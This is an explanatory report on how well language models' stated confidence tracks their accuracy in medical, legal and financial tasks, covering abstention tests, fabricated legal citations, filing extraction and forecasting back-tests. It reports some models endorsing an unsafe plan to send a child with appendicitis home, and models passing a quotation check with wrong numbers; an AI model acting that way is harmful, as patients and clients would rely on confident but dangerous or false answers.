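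Answering when they should not could still be a habit models show on exams, since most tests reward guessing. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, provide the best check on this because they tested the same five models with and without answer options. They used MedQA questions with the correct option removed, 861 health conversations from the HealthBench test, and 191 requests that doctors wrote to elicit unsafe advice. They then repeated the tests with an added prompt telling the model to abstain when unsure, ask for missing details and refer urgent cases. The table gives the share of cases in which each model answered when it should not have, first with the ordinary prompt and then with the safety prompt.

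| Model | MedQA, no right option | Health conversations | Unsafe requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% → 42% | 21% → 16% | 74% → 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% → 65% | 25% → 19% | 59% → 51% |
| Grok 3 | 75% → 29% | 24% → 16% | 90% → 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% → 48% | 34% → 28% | 77% → 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% → 53% | 45% → 38% | 91% → 82% |

The failure extends beyond exams. One unsafe request described a five-year-old with textbook signs of appendicitis and asked for notes to send the child home with antibiotics. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 3 went along with the plan under both prompts, but Gemini 2.5 Pro refused.

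The exam scores are a poor predictor of which model fails least on the other tests. Claude Opus 4.7 did worst on the altered MedQA questions and best on the unsafe requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on MedQA and second worst on the conversations. A hospital that chose a model by its abstention rate on altered exam questions could easily choose the wrong one.

The safety prompt is worth using because it helped every model on every test and, for all but Grok 3, lowered accuracy on the unaltered exam questions by only about one point. Even with the prompt, all five models gave unsafe advice on more than half of the requests designed to elicit it. Other language models graded the open-ended answers, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, but different graders largely agreed.

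### When facts are missing

In these conversations, when the user left out important details but described something urgent, the models answered too soon in 19% of cases on average, compared with 81% when details were missing and nothing sounded dangerous. The models respond much more to signs of danger than to missing information. This is a risk because a serious illness can start with a vague, harmless-sounding complaint.

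Tahermazandarani and colleagues added warnings to their exam questions, the strongest of which told the model that the information might be insufficient to diagnose with certainty. GPT-5's average confidence fell from 81% to 80%, and GPT-4o's from 91% to 90%. They treat this as a failure to register uncertainty, but a well-calibrated model had no reason to lower its confidence, because the warnings left the clinical facts unchanged and accuracy did not fall. The result counts against GPT-4o only because it was already overconfident without the warnings.

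In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to find and delete the key details in exam questions, then gave models the option to abstain. Human annotators who read a sample judged that abstaining was right in 78% of cases. The model abstained in only 13% of those cases. When it did abstain, the annotators agreed 71% of the time.

Machcha and colleagues report that 71% of the model's abstentions were right, which they take to mean that it rarely abstains without need. But abstaining at random would have been right 78% of the time, because 78% of the cases called for abstention. The sample also seems to have been tiny. The percentages fit 49 questions, of which 38 called for abstention, with the model abstaining on seven and being right on five. Seven abstentions are far too few to show whether the model picks the right moments. There is better evidence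 that it misses most of the cases that call for abstention, since it caught only five of the 38, and even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for that share is only about 27%.

The same study measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which uses past scored cases to build sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen average rate, here 90%. A larger set means more uncertainty. Deleting key details enlarged the sets less than adding an option to abstain did. The extra option may enlarge the sets by itself, but the models' internal probabilities, which the method uses to build the sets, seem to change little when facts are missing.

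In a real consultation, the facts arrive gradually, and confidence should rise as they do. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, tested whether models' confidence does this, using 583 cases, some of them real dialogues between doctors and patients. They revealed each case in steps from 1% to 100% of the information, and at each step the model gave a diagnosis without a list of options. They compared 27 ways of getting a confidence score by how well the scores separated correct diagnoses from wrong ones and how closely they rose with accuracy.

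No type of method was best in every test. On the exam cases, some ways of asking for stated confidence did markedly worse than token probability and repeated sampling, consistent with the earlier results for GPT-4o, but on the dialogues some of them did better. The advantage of token probability in Bentegeac and colleagues' study may therefore be partly specific to exam questions.

Ren and colleagues also built a method of their own, called MedConf, which works in four steps:

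1. The model makes a provisional diagnosis.
2. It looks up the typical symptoms of that disease in a medical source.
3. It marks which of these the patient's account supports, contradicts or leaves out.
4. A weighted sum of the marks becomes the confidence score.

Missing information directly lowers MedConf's score, which doesn't happen with the exam-based methods. On synthetic patient dialogues with the open model Llama 3.1, MedConf's AUROC was 0.129 higher than the average of the 27 other methods, and higher than the best of them by a smaller margin. This is encouraging evidence that confidence can track how complete the information is. But the evidence concerns discrimination and correlation, so a MedConf score of 90% does not necessarily mean a 90% chance of being right.

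In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) let three 2026 models give a diagnosis, ask for missing information, or pass the case to a clinician. They tested the models on 50 synthetic patients, each at four stages of information, for 200 situations in total. They recorded what the models did and whether their diagnoses were right, but did not measure calibration. They also had no reference answer for when asking or deferring was the right choice.

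At least two of the models disagreed on what to do in 137 of the 200 situations. When given all the available information, Gemini 3.7 Flash made a diagnosis 92% of the time, while Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more information in half the cases. The models were not told that there was no more to ask for. GPT-5.6 Terra passed cases to a clinician more often than Gemini did. A hospital that lets the model decide when to defer therefore also chooses a deferral policy when it chooses a model, and it may not know what that policy is.

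Giving Qwen the option to ask a question did not make it safer. When it could only diagnose or abstain, it gave 137 diagnoses, of which 32 were wrong. When it could also ask one question, it gave 108 diagnoses, of which 30 were wrong. The share of diagnoses that were wrong rose from 23% to 28%, and clinicians would have had more cases left to handle. The fall in correct diagnoses, from 105 to 78, was too large to attribute to chance, but chance could explain the small change in wrong ones.

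Qwen's choice of questions may be part of the reason. It gave a diagnosis 68% of the time after receiving the fact it had asked for, and 57% of the time after receiving a randomly chosen one. Those diagnoses were right 65% and 67% of the time, respectively. Receiving the requested fact may have made the model more likely to give a diagnosis without making its diagnoses more accurate, although the difference between 68% and 57% falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

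### Medical images

Models that read scans are even more overconfident. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on three sets of questions, mostly about radiology images. Every model was overconfident, by 19 to 34 points, when confidence was estimated from 20 repeated samples. Overconfidence was greater when models wrote their own answers than when they chose from fixed ones, which is another reason to be wary of multiple-choice results.

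Neither using a larger model nor changing the prompt consistently improved calibration. Byun and colleagues tried step-by-step reasoning, warnings about penalties for errors and several ways of asking for confidence. The only variant that made stated confidence more accurate asked for several candidate answers with a probability for each. For mid-sized models on open-ended questions, it reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) only from 0.42 with the plain prompt to 0.36.

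Correcting the scores afterwards worked much better. Platt scaling, a standard method, replaces each confidence $c$ with

$$c' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(ac+b)}}$$

where a computer chooses $a$ and $b$ to fit a set of cases with known answers. This cut the ECE of stated confidence on open-ended questions from 0.42 to 0.04. It needs no retraining, only a few hundred or thousand scored cases similar to the ones the model will meet.

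But AUROC stays the same, as in the earlier example with corrected labels, because the curve rises when $a$ is positive and so keeps the answers in the same order. This limits what a doctor gains. If a model is right about 60% of the time and its scores only weakly separate right answers from wrong ones, calibrated scores will mostly be near 60%, and a doctor will still have to check nearly every answer.

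Better discrimination between right and wrong answers requires new information. Byun and colleagues compared a model's answers before and after altering the image, which can expose answers based on language patterns rather than the picture. Adding this signal to stated confidence raised AUROC on open-ended questions by about 0.10 on average, and from 0.61 to 0.74 for InternVL3-8B, a mid-sized open model. On questions with fixed answers, the same model's AUROC rose only from 0.52 to 0.55, still close to guessing. The difference between a model's internal scores for "yes" and "no" was more useful on those questions, but a doctor with only a chat window cannot see those scores.

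## Can a lawyer tell from a model's confidence when it is wrong?

A lawyer usually could not tell from a model's confidence when it was wrong, in the case of the models that researchers tested in 2023 and 2024. Published evidence on current models seems to be scarce. But lawyers have an advantage over doctors, because a legal answer usually rests on cases and statutes that anyone can look up. A lawyer can therefore check much of the answer without knowing how sure the model was.

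### The early tests

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four models more than 800,000 questions about real American court cases. The questions covered 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of federal courts and were of 14 kinds, from whether a case exists to what its central holding is. On direct questions that the researchers could check against records, GPT-4 gave false answers 58% of the time and Llama 2, an open model from Meta, 88%. The models rarely declined to answer.

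The models did best when asked whether a case exists, partly because they tended to say yes about any case. All the cases in the main test were real, so a model that always says yes would get a perfect score, just as the earlier model that gave every answer 74% confidence got a perfect ECE. When asked whether two Supreme Court cases agreed with each other, the models were wrong about half the time. A model that always answered "agree" would have been wrong only 43% of the time, because 2,839 of the 5,000 pairs did agree.

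For questions with no recorded answer, Dahl and colleagues asked each question twice and looked for contradictions. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. Repeated-sampling methods also treat agreement as a sign that the answers are right. Dahl and colleagues declined to do this because it works only if a model's more consistent answers are also more accurate, and they saw little reason in their results on legal questions to assume that.

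They also found that the models' confidence scores were poorly calibrated unless someone recalibrated them afterwards. As with Platt scaling on medical images, recalibration usually doesn't change how well the scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Errors were more common for lower courts and less prominent cases. Among Supreme Court cases, they were most common for the oldest and newest, according to a summary by Stanford's AI institute, HAI. Lawyers need the least help with famous cases, so if a model's stated confidence does not fall when a case is obscure, the model will be most overconfident where lawyers are most likely to rely on it.

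Legal research companies hoped to solve the problem with retrieval. Their software searches a legal database and gives the documents it finds to a language model, which writes the answer from them. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put over 200 legal questions to three such tools and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly stated that a source supported a point, and as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or failed to give proper citations.

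| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Hallucinated share of complete answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | About 17% | About 18% | About 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | About 33% | About 25% | About 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | Under 23% | About 17% | Over 60% | Over 40% |

The last column matters most here because it is close to the error rate among answers a lawyer would accept. A lawyer can see when a tool refuses or leaves out its citations, so an incomplete answer is a kind of abstention. Ask Practical Law AI abstained far more than the others, but its remaining answers were wrong about as often as Westlaw's and about twice as often as those of Lexis+ AI. Its abstentions didn't target the questions it was likely to get wrong, so a lawyer could infer very little about whether an answer was right from the fact that the tool gave one.

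All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 without retrieval. The test used about 200 questions, so each percentage could be off by several points, and the companies have had more than two years to improve their products.

### What newer tests measure

More recent work has mostly looked at whether models make or find errors in legal documents. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a test by the legal AI company Harvey in which models wrote briefs for real cases. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that later courts had set aside.

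For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and tested whether AI could find them. GPT-5, now more than a year old, found 83% of the errors when it could search legal databases and the web, nearly 20 percentage points more than without searching (Princeton CITP, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*).

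These results are useful for understanding errors, but they don't show whether legal answers given with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time, or whether a model is less sure of the citations it gets wrong. Devic and colleagues had already found no shared test set dedicated to law in the papers they examined. Starting to fill this gap would take fairly little work, because the Princeton researchers know where the errors are. A tester could ask a model how likely each citation is to be sound and calculate ECE and AUROC from the replies.

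### Five checks on a citation

Such a test would have to define "sound", because a citation can fail in at least five ways. The table lists them roughly in order of difficulty.

| Check | What software can do | What is left for a lawyer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The case exists | Look it up in a database. GPT-5 with search caught 100% of invented cases | Follow up on citations that the database lacks |
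| The quotation is in it | Search the text. GPT-5 with search caught 83% of misquotations | Check that the context does not change the meaning |
| It supports the proposition | Compare the claim with the opinion. GPT-5 with search caught 84% of misrepresented cases | Read the case |
| It is still good law | Look it up in a citator, a database of how later courts have treated each case | Decide whether the overruled part is the part that matters |
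| It applies to these facts | Filter by court and jurisdiction | Judge whether the cases are similar enough |

The overall detection rate of 83% is about as low as the lowest rate in the table, so the set probably includes other errors that were harder to find. If a brief misrepresents three cases and the software has an 84% chance of catching each one, it has only a 59% chance of catching all three. These figures leave out false alarms, which affect how much time the software saves.

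A lawyer shouldn't need a language model to check a quotation if the full text is available. According to Skadden's *Robo-Counsel* (2025), a Delaware judge in *An v. Archblock* searched the Westlaw database and confirmed that quotations in a motion appeared in no federal or state case there.

An answer can pass the first three checks and still be badly wrong. Lexis+ AI, asked about abortion law, applied the "undue burden" standard from *Casey*. The case is real and did set that standard, but the Supreme Court overruled it in 2022. The last check is the hardest to automate, and competent lawyers can disagree about its result, so there may be no reference answer.

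The five checks also show why a single confidence number is ambiguous. Suppose a case certainly exists, and the chances of passing the other four checks, each given that the earlier ones succeeded, are 98%, 90%, 97% and 90%. The chance that a lawyer can rely on the citation is

$$1 \times 0.98 \times 0.90 \times 0.97 \times 0.90 \approx 0.77$$

A model's stated confidence in a citation could correctly be 100% if it means the probability that the case is real, and 77% if it means the probability that the citation is safe to use. Unless the prompt specifies which, nobody can tell whether either number is well calibrated.

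### When the quotation marks come off

*Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, shows how a correction can miss the underlying error. The judge's letter to the lawyers, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (Will, 2026), describes how the plaintiffs' side filed a brief in January 2026 that it had revised with an AI tool and had not verified. The opposing side pointed out fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and false statements of law. The plaintiffs' side filed a corrected brief the next day, but it dealt with the fabricated quotations by deleting the quotation marks and keeping the sentences.

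One of them cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that fiduciaries, people with a duty to act for someone else, almost always have financial interests in line with those they serve. The case is real, but it is about using a company's money for personal benefit, and the judge did not find the idea anywhere in it. Counsel still insisted that the cited authorities were real and supported the argument.

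The correction, which removed the quotation marks, made the error harder to find. A search for the quoted words would have found nothing, which is strong evidence of fabrication. Without the quotation marks, the same sentence looks like a paraphrase, and a lawyer can show that a paraphrase is false only by reading the case. A model that rewrites a doubtful quotation as a paraphrase would also make any error harder to find, even if its stated confidence stayed the same.

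Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that in November the court ordered the lawyer who signed the brief to pay \$2,500 but did not penalize the firm. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation check to a junior attorney and a paralegal. The plaintiffs had already won the fee dispute in February. Because a side can win with a brief full of bad citations, a tester can't use the outcome of a case to grade them.

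### Where confidence could save work

The earlier threshold, one minus the cost of a check divided by the cost of an error, helps to show which checks a lawyer could ever skip. Looking up whether a case exists costs almost nothing. If it costs one cent and a fake case costs \$2,500, the threshold is

$$1 - \frac{0.01}{2500} = 99.9996\%$$

No stated confidence is likely to justify skipping that check, and the confidence needed is even higher because the client can also lose. A federal judge in New York imposed case-ending sanctions on an attorney over false AI citations and later ordered him to pay nearly \$39,000 (Law360, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay \$39K*).

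If reading a case takes \$200 of a lawyer's time and an error costs \$10,000, skipping the reading saves money on average only when the model's answer is more than 98% likely to be right. A model with reliable confidence at that level could save a lot of reading. Confidence would therefore be most valuable for judging whether a case supports the point, is still good law and fits the facts, but these are also the questions on which calibration is hardest to measure.

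Even a 98% chance that each citation is sound is too low for a whole brief. If a brief has 30 citations and their chances are independent, the chance that all of them are sound is $0.98^{30}$, or about 55%. For a 95% chance of all 30 being sound, each would need to be about 99.8% likely to be sound.

The errors may also go uncaught when doubtful citations are passed to a person. In *Lexos v. Overstock*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that all five of one side's attorneys had broken the rules by signing filings with fabricated and misrepresented authorities. Having several attorneys sign a filing adds little protection if each assumes that someone else has read the cases.

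### Why a link can mislead

Many legal tools attach a link to each citation. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", but Magesh and colleagues concluded that promises of this kind were overstated. The slogan could still be true in the narrow sense that every link leads to a real document. Even then, the answer can misdescribe the document or rely on a case that later courts have overruled.

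Whether a link should make a reader more confident depends on how often it also appears next to wrong answers. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{odds of being right, given a link} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{link} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{link} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

Suppose a chatbot without retrieval is right 80% of the time, or odds of 4 to 1. It names a real case in 95% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. A lawyer who looks up the case and finds it should raise the odds to 4 × 0.95 / 0.40, or 9.5 to 1, which is about 90%. Now suppose a retrieval tool is also right 80% of the time but links every answer to a real case. Right and wrong answers are then equally likely to have a real case, so finding one leaves the chance of being right at 80%, and the link has an AUROC of 0.5 as a confidence score.

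Retrieval can still help by making false answers less common, as it did in the 2024 test. But it also removes a warning sign. Lawyers have learned from news stories that a made-up case means a bad answer, and many will probably infer that a real case means a good one. That inference is reasonable for a chatbot that invents cases and mostly wrong for a tool that can't. (Magesh and colleagues tested the tools and not their readers, so how strongly lawyers respond to links is a separate question.)

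A link makes an answer easier to check for a lawyer who clicks and reads the source, especially if it opens at the relevant passage. Lawyers learn almost nothing about the answer just from seeing that it has a link.

### What the case counts measure

Court decisions about fake citations are the most visible sign of how often these checks fail. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps the best-known database of these decisions. It held 712 in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

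The number of cases in the database now seems to be falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools.

That may well be right, but late additions could explain part of the fall. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. The database held only 712 at the end of 2025, so Charlotin must have added about 230 older cases since then, a quarter of the total for those years. Older cases are still being added. The software vendor Vaquill (2026) recorded 2,184 cases on 10 October, and the database grew by 150 in the following six weeks or so. Only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of those additions were older. The drop from the first quarter to the third is only 19%, and further additions could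 shrink it a good deal.

The count is also a poor guide to how often models are wrong. A case enters the database only if somebody notices the error, a judge writes about it and Charlotin finds the decision. In one case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania identified eight citations that misstated the law, came from the wrong jurisdiction or contained inaccurate quotations. The opposing side had flagged one nonexistent quotation. About two thirds of the cases are American, and Charlotin says American court information is easier to get. Most cases involve people representing themselves, so they are also weak evidence of how carefully lawyers check.

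Counts of AI-fabricated citations can also be too high. In December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a brief in *State v. Smith*. The lawyer denied using generative AI to write the section that cited them, and the court did not determine where the citations came from. Another tracker, run by Axis Intelligence, listed it as an AI incident anyway, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026). A British tracker reached 100 cases in October, but that total includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

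The biggest problem is that nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written citations, so 2,334 cases could reflect a high error rate in a few filings or a low one in many. Sobel, Liu and Park came closer to a rate by examining millions of filings from 2015 to 2025. They found that about 6% of citations were defective every year, including before generative AI, with no spike (Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) reproduces the abstract).

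This is good evidence that AI has not caused a large increase in invalid citations in the courts, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. If 2% of citations in 2025 came from unchecked AI output and a tenth of those were fake, the overall rate would rise from 6% to only 6.2%. Sobel, Liu and Park stress how hard it is to tell a hallucination from a human mistake at this scale. A search for invalid citations would also miss errors like the one in *Leiske*, because *Perconti* is a real case.

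## What has been measured in finance?

A model's stated confidence means different things for different kinds of financial answers. Some answers are easier to check than a legal citation. For example, anyone can look up a bank's 2025 revenue in its annual report. Others are harder to check than a diagnosis, because nobody can know today whether a company will repay a loan in 2031.

| Task | What 90% confidence should mean | When anyone can check |
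| --- | --- | --- |
| Extracting a figure from a filing | Nine in ten such figures match the document | At once |
| Judging an economic or credit question | Nine in ten such judgments match an expert's label or a study's result | Partly, since experts and studies can disagree |
| Forecasting | Nine in ten such events happen | After the event, and only over many forecasts |

There is much less evidence on model confidence in finance than in medicine. Finance seems to have no study comparable to Boie and colleagues' test across 20 medical specialties. Most financial studies test small open models, measure accuracy without confidence, or include only a few financial questions. Research on abstention in finance covered only text until *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (2026) looked at charts and scanned documents.

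### Reading company filings

*Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) tested ten small open models on 1,000 questions about large American companies' recent reports to the securities regulator. Each question came with three pages. The model had to give the number, the page and a quotation containing the number, or answer "not found". Software checked whether the quotation was on the page and contained the number.

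The models reported no confidence scores, but passing these checks can play the same role, since it could decide which answers an analyst uses without opening the filing. Qwen3.5-9B, the most accurate model without extra reasoning, gave about 724 right answers that passed and 36 wrong ones. Its accepted-answer error rate was therefore about 5%. For Phi-4, an older Microsoft model, it was 23%. (These rates leave out questions whose answer was missing from the pages.)

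Most of the errors that passed came from the right line of the filing. In 57% of them the model got the scale or unit wrong, for example by confusing thousands with millions, and in 30% it took a number from the wrong column. When asked about a nine-month change in Bank of America's derivatives, Qwen quoted the correct line but reported 2,874 instead of 3,145. An answer can therefore include a genuine quotation and still give the wrong number, much as a legal answer can link to a real case and still be wrong.

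Giving models a second try at answers that failed the check raised accuracy by up to 3.9 points. But it never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed, and it clearly increased that number for four models. A model can pass the check by finding a line that happens to contain its wrong number.

Abstention worked better than on the medical tests, probably because a missing number is easier to notice than a missing symptom. When the requested figure was missing, the models answered "not found" between 78% and 100% of the time. However, Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, which scored 100%, correctly extracted only 42% of the figures that were there.

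Many questions also require a calculation, such as the growth in revenue between two years. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) tested three open models on about 6,100 questions of this kind from FinQA, a set that financial analysts wrote. Each model answered every question once, then eight more times to measure agreement. Even when all eight answers matched the first, that answer was wrong 15% to 23% of the time, depending on the model. A model can repeat the same mistake in every answer, such as dividing by the wrong year's revenue.

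Qwen3-8B answered 70% of the questions correctly and Llama 3.1 answered 60%, but agreement separated right answers from wrong ones much better for Llama, with an AUROC of 0.82 compared with 0.65 for Qwen.

Wang also calculated what share of errors a reviewer would catch by checking the 20% of Qwen's answers that looked most doubtful. Ranking the answers by the model's own true-or-false judgment of each one caught 37% of the errors. A probe, a small classifier trained to read the model's internal state, caught 45%, more than twice as many as checking at random, but about 21% of the unchecked answers would still be wrong. When Wang trained the probe on one set of filing questions and tested it on another, it lost its advantage and usually did worse than signals that take less computation, such as token probability.

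Stated confidence looks weak on this kind of task too. *Improved LLM Agents for Financial Document Question Answering* (2025) describes a test in which two models labeled their answers confident or not confident. The stronger model labeled 89% of its answers confident, and 75% of those were right. These figures imply that it labeled about four in five of its wrong answers confident.

*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) reports an average ECE of 0.279 and an AUROC of 0.60 for confidence stated as a number by six open reasoning models. Stated confidence had the worst calibration of the ten methods in the main comparison, but the other methods had the advantage of first learning from thousands of scored answers. Only one of the six test sets was financial.

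### Judging economic and credit questions

*Op-Fed* (2025) tested the stated confidence of newer commercial models on a judgment task, using transcripts from the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee and human labels as the reference answers. GPT-5 had an ECE of 0.20 when identifying opinions and 0.14 on a task about monetary policy. The much cheaper GPT-5 nano did better on both, at 0.13 and 0.06. GPT-5's errors were large compared with its 0.06 on medical exam questions, though the tasks are too different for a strict comparison.

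In *EconCausal*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025) built a larger test from 2,595 published papers in economics and finance. A typical question describes a setting and asks, for example, whether a higher minimum wage raised employment, lowered it, had no significant effect or had mixed effects. The reference answer is what the paper reported, so a model could be marked wrong for a sensible answer that another study would have supported.

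Lee and colleagues measured calibration only for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and used its token probabilities instead of its stated confidence. The worst ECE, 0.839, was for finance questions where the underlying paper had found no significant effect. However, they calculated ECE separately for each true answer, which can produce a high ECE even for a perfectly calibrated model. For example, if a model answers "positive" to 100 questions with 80% confidence, and 80 of the effects are positive and 20 are null, its overall ECE is 0. On the 20 null effects alone, its ECE is 0.80 because all of those answers are wrong.

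The figure does suggest that GPT-4o was overconfident, but for a different reason. An ECE of 0.839 implies that the model's average confidence on those questions was roughly 84% or more. It got only 66% of all the finance questions right, and a calibrated model's average confidence would have matched that accuracy.

In a second analysis, Lee and colleagues removed the description of the setting from the questions and added "Unknown" as an option. GPT-4o chose "Unknown" in only 6.8% of the economics questions and 9.4% of the finance questions. This is weaker evidence of a failure to abstain than the medical test with hidden questions, because a model can often guess well without the setting. In a related test on 19 models, adding the setting raised average accuracy only from 68% to 74%.

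Newer models are clearly more accurate. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 83% of the finance questions correctly. The study does not measure whether its confidence also improved.

In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri and colleagues (2025) asked three small open models to predict which loans borrowers would repay. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.67, compared with 0.73 for a conventional statistical model trained on loan data. The study did not test calibration. A low ECE alone would have meant little, because about 80% of the loans were good, and a model that gave every applicant an 80% chance of repaying would have an ECE close to 0. These results give a bank little reason to take default probabilities from a small language model when a cheaper conventional model does better.

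### Forecasting

In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. On the more recent half, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. A forecast that gave every question the same probability, equal to the share of questions that resolved "yes", scored 0.216, so the models did only a little better. The models had no web access, which probably held them back.

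Only 14 of the roughly 1,500 recent questions were about finance. On those, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.101 and the newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.218. The difference means very little, because a single confident mistake can add 0.07 to an average over 14 questions. Li and colleagues also cite an earlier test on 300 questions from Kalshi, another betting site, in which leading models were overconfident and mostly did worse than the constant forecast.

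Many financial forecasts are about amounts. A model can express uncertainty about an amount with a prediction interval, such as "between 2% and 4%, with 90% confidence". For *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions, 258 of them about business, finance and technology. The models could search older news articles.

| Model | Share of true values inside the 90% interval |
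| --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

A 90% interval should miss the true value one time in ten, but even the best model's intervals missed it twice as often. With 1,000 questions, a gap that large can't be due to chance. The prompt's wording also mattered, as GPT-5.4's intervals contained the true value only 68% of the time when the prompt did not specify 90%. These results cover all subjects together, so the models could be better or worse on finance alone.

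According to *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2024), GPT-4's 80% intervals for monthly stock returns contained 76.9% of the outcomes. Intervals from the 10th to the 90th percentile of past returns would have contained 79.0%. GPT-4 was therefore fairly well calibrated, but less so than this simple method.

### Why back-tests can mislead

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so people in finance often use back-testing, which means scoring a method on past data as if the outcomes were still unknown. This works for a formula that uses only old prices, but a language model may have read about the outcomes during training.

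Suppose a model can predict whether a stock will rise with 55% accuracy, and always states 70% confidence. In a back-test, it remembers the outcome on a third of the dates. Its accuracy is then

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.55 = 0.70$$

The back-test shows perfect calibration. On new dates the model has nothing to remember, and it is overconfident by 15 points.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, showed that Llama 3.3 has this kind of memory. They gave the model only a company's name, stock symbol and a date, and asked whether the price went up or down, with "unknown" as a third option. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, the model gave "up" a probability of 99.99%. Kodak had announced a large government loan the day before, and its shares rose as much as 318%.

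For dates after its training data ended in December 2023, the model abstained correctly, putting almost all the probability on "unknown". But in a normal back-test the model also gets a headline, and its recall can be mistaken for a forecast. Gao and colleagues found that predictions from headlines were more strongly related to the next day's returns where the model's recall was stronger. This difference disappeared in 2024.

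The best way to prevent leakage is to test only on events after the training cutoff, but researchers can still apply the wrong date. Li and colleagues treated events from 30 June 2025 onward as new to all four Claude models, although they list a later cutoff for three of them. Leakage probably did not help those three much, since Opus 4.1, the model with the earlier cutoff, scored best.

Such tests also take time. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, had four models estimate 16 American economic indicators every hour until the official release. After six months, GPT-5 was about as accurate as a survey of professional economists. The models made many estimates of each figure, but most of the indicators come out monthly, so the test produced only about 90 outcomes. With 90 outcomes, a forecaster who is right 90% of the time could score 84% or 96%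 by chance. The test also can't show whether the models were calibrated, because they gave single figures with no confidence levels. Newer models have since overtaken the four tested.

Other remedies avoid the wait but have costs of their own:

- Removing names and dates from the prompt is cheap, but Gao and colleagues warn that subtler forms of memory remain.
- Training a model only on text from before a chosen date prevents leakage by design. *DatedGPT* (2026) does this with a series of small models, and doing the same for a leading model would be very expensive.
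- Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, weaken the influence of remembered outcomes while the model is answering. This needs no retraining, and it raised the correlation between model rankings on old and new data from 0.78 to 0.85, so it helps but doesn't remove the need for new data.

### When an accurate probability is not enough

Even a forecast that passes a clean test can lead to a bad decision if the losses are rare and large. Suppose a trade earns \$1,000 if a company survives the year and loses \$200,000 if it fails. A model gives the company a 99% chance of surviving, and this is exactly right. The average result is

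$$0.99 \times 1{,}000 - 0.01 \times 200{,}000 = -1{,}010$$

The trade loses money on average unless the chance of survival is above about 99.5%. If the model's stated confidence had been 99.6%, the same calculation would have shown an average profit of \$196. That error of 0.6 points adds only 0.000036 to the average Brier score, so an ordinary calibration test would almost certainly not detect it.

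A back-test could also miss it. Over 100 independent trades of this kind, there is a 37% chance that no company fails. The record would then show a \$100,000 profit and no losses, even though the next 100 trades might come in a worse market.

Prediction intervals don't solve this problem, because a 90% interval doesn't show how bad the other 10% of outcomes can be. Qin and Andriushchenko also found that the gap between stated and actual coverage widened as they raised the requested confidence level from 80% to 95%. The models were therefore least reliable about the extreme outcomes that matter most for large losses.

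One improvement is to weight errors by their consequences. Zhao and colleagues give more weight to indicators whose surprises usually move share prices more. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) ranks forecasting models by Brier score, calibration and betting returns. The rankings differ, so a buyer who checks only one could pick the wrong model.

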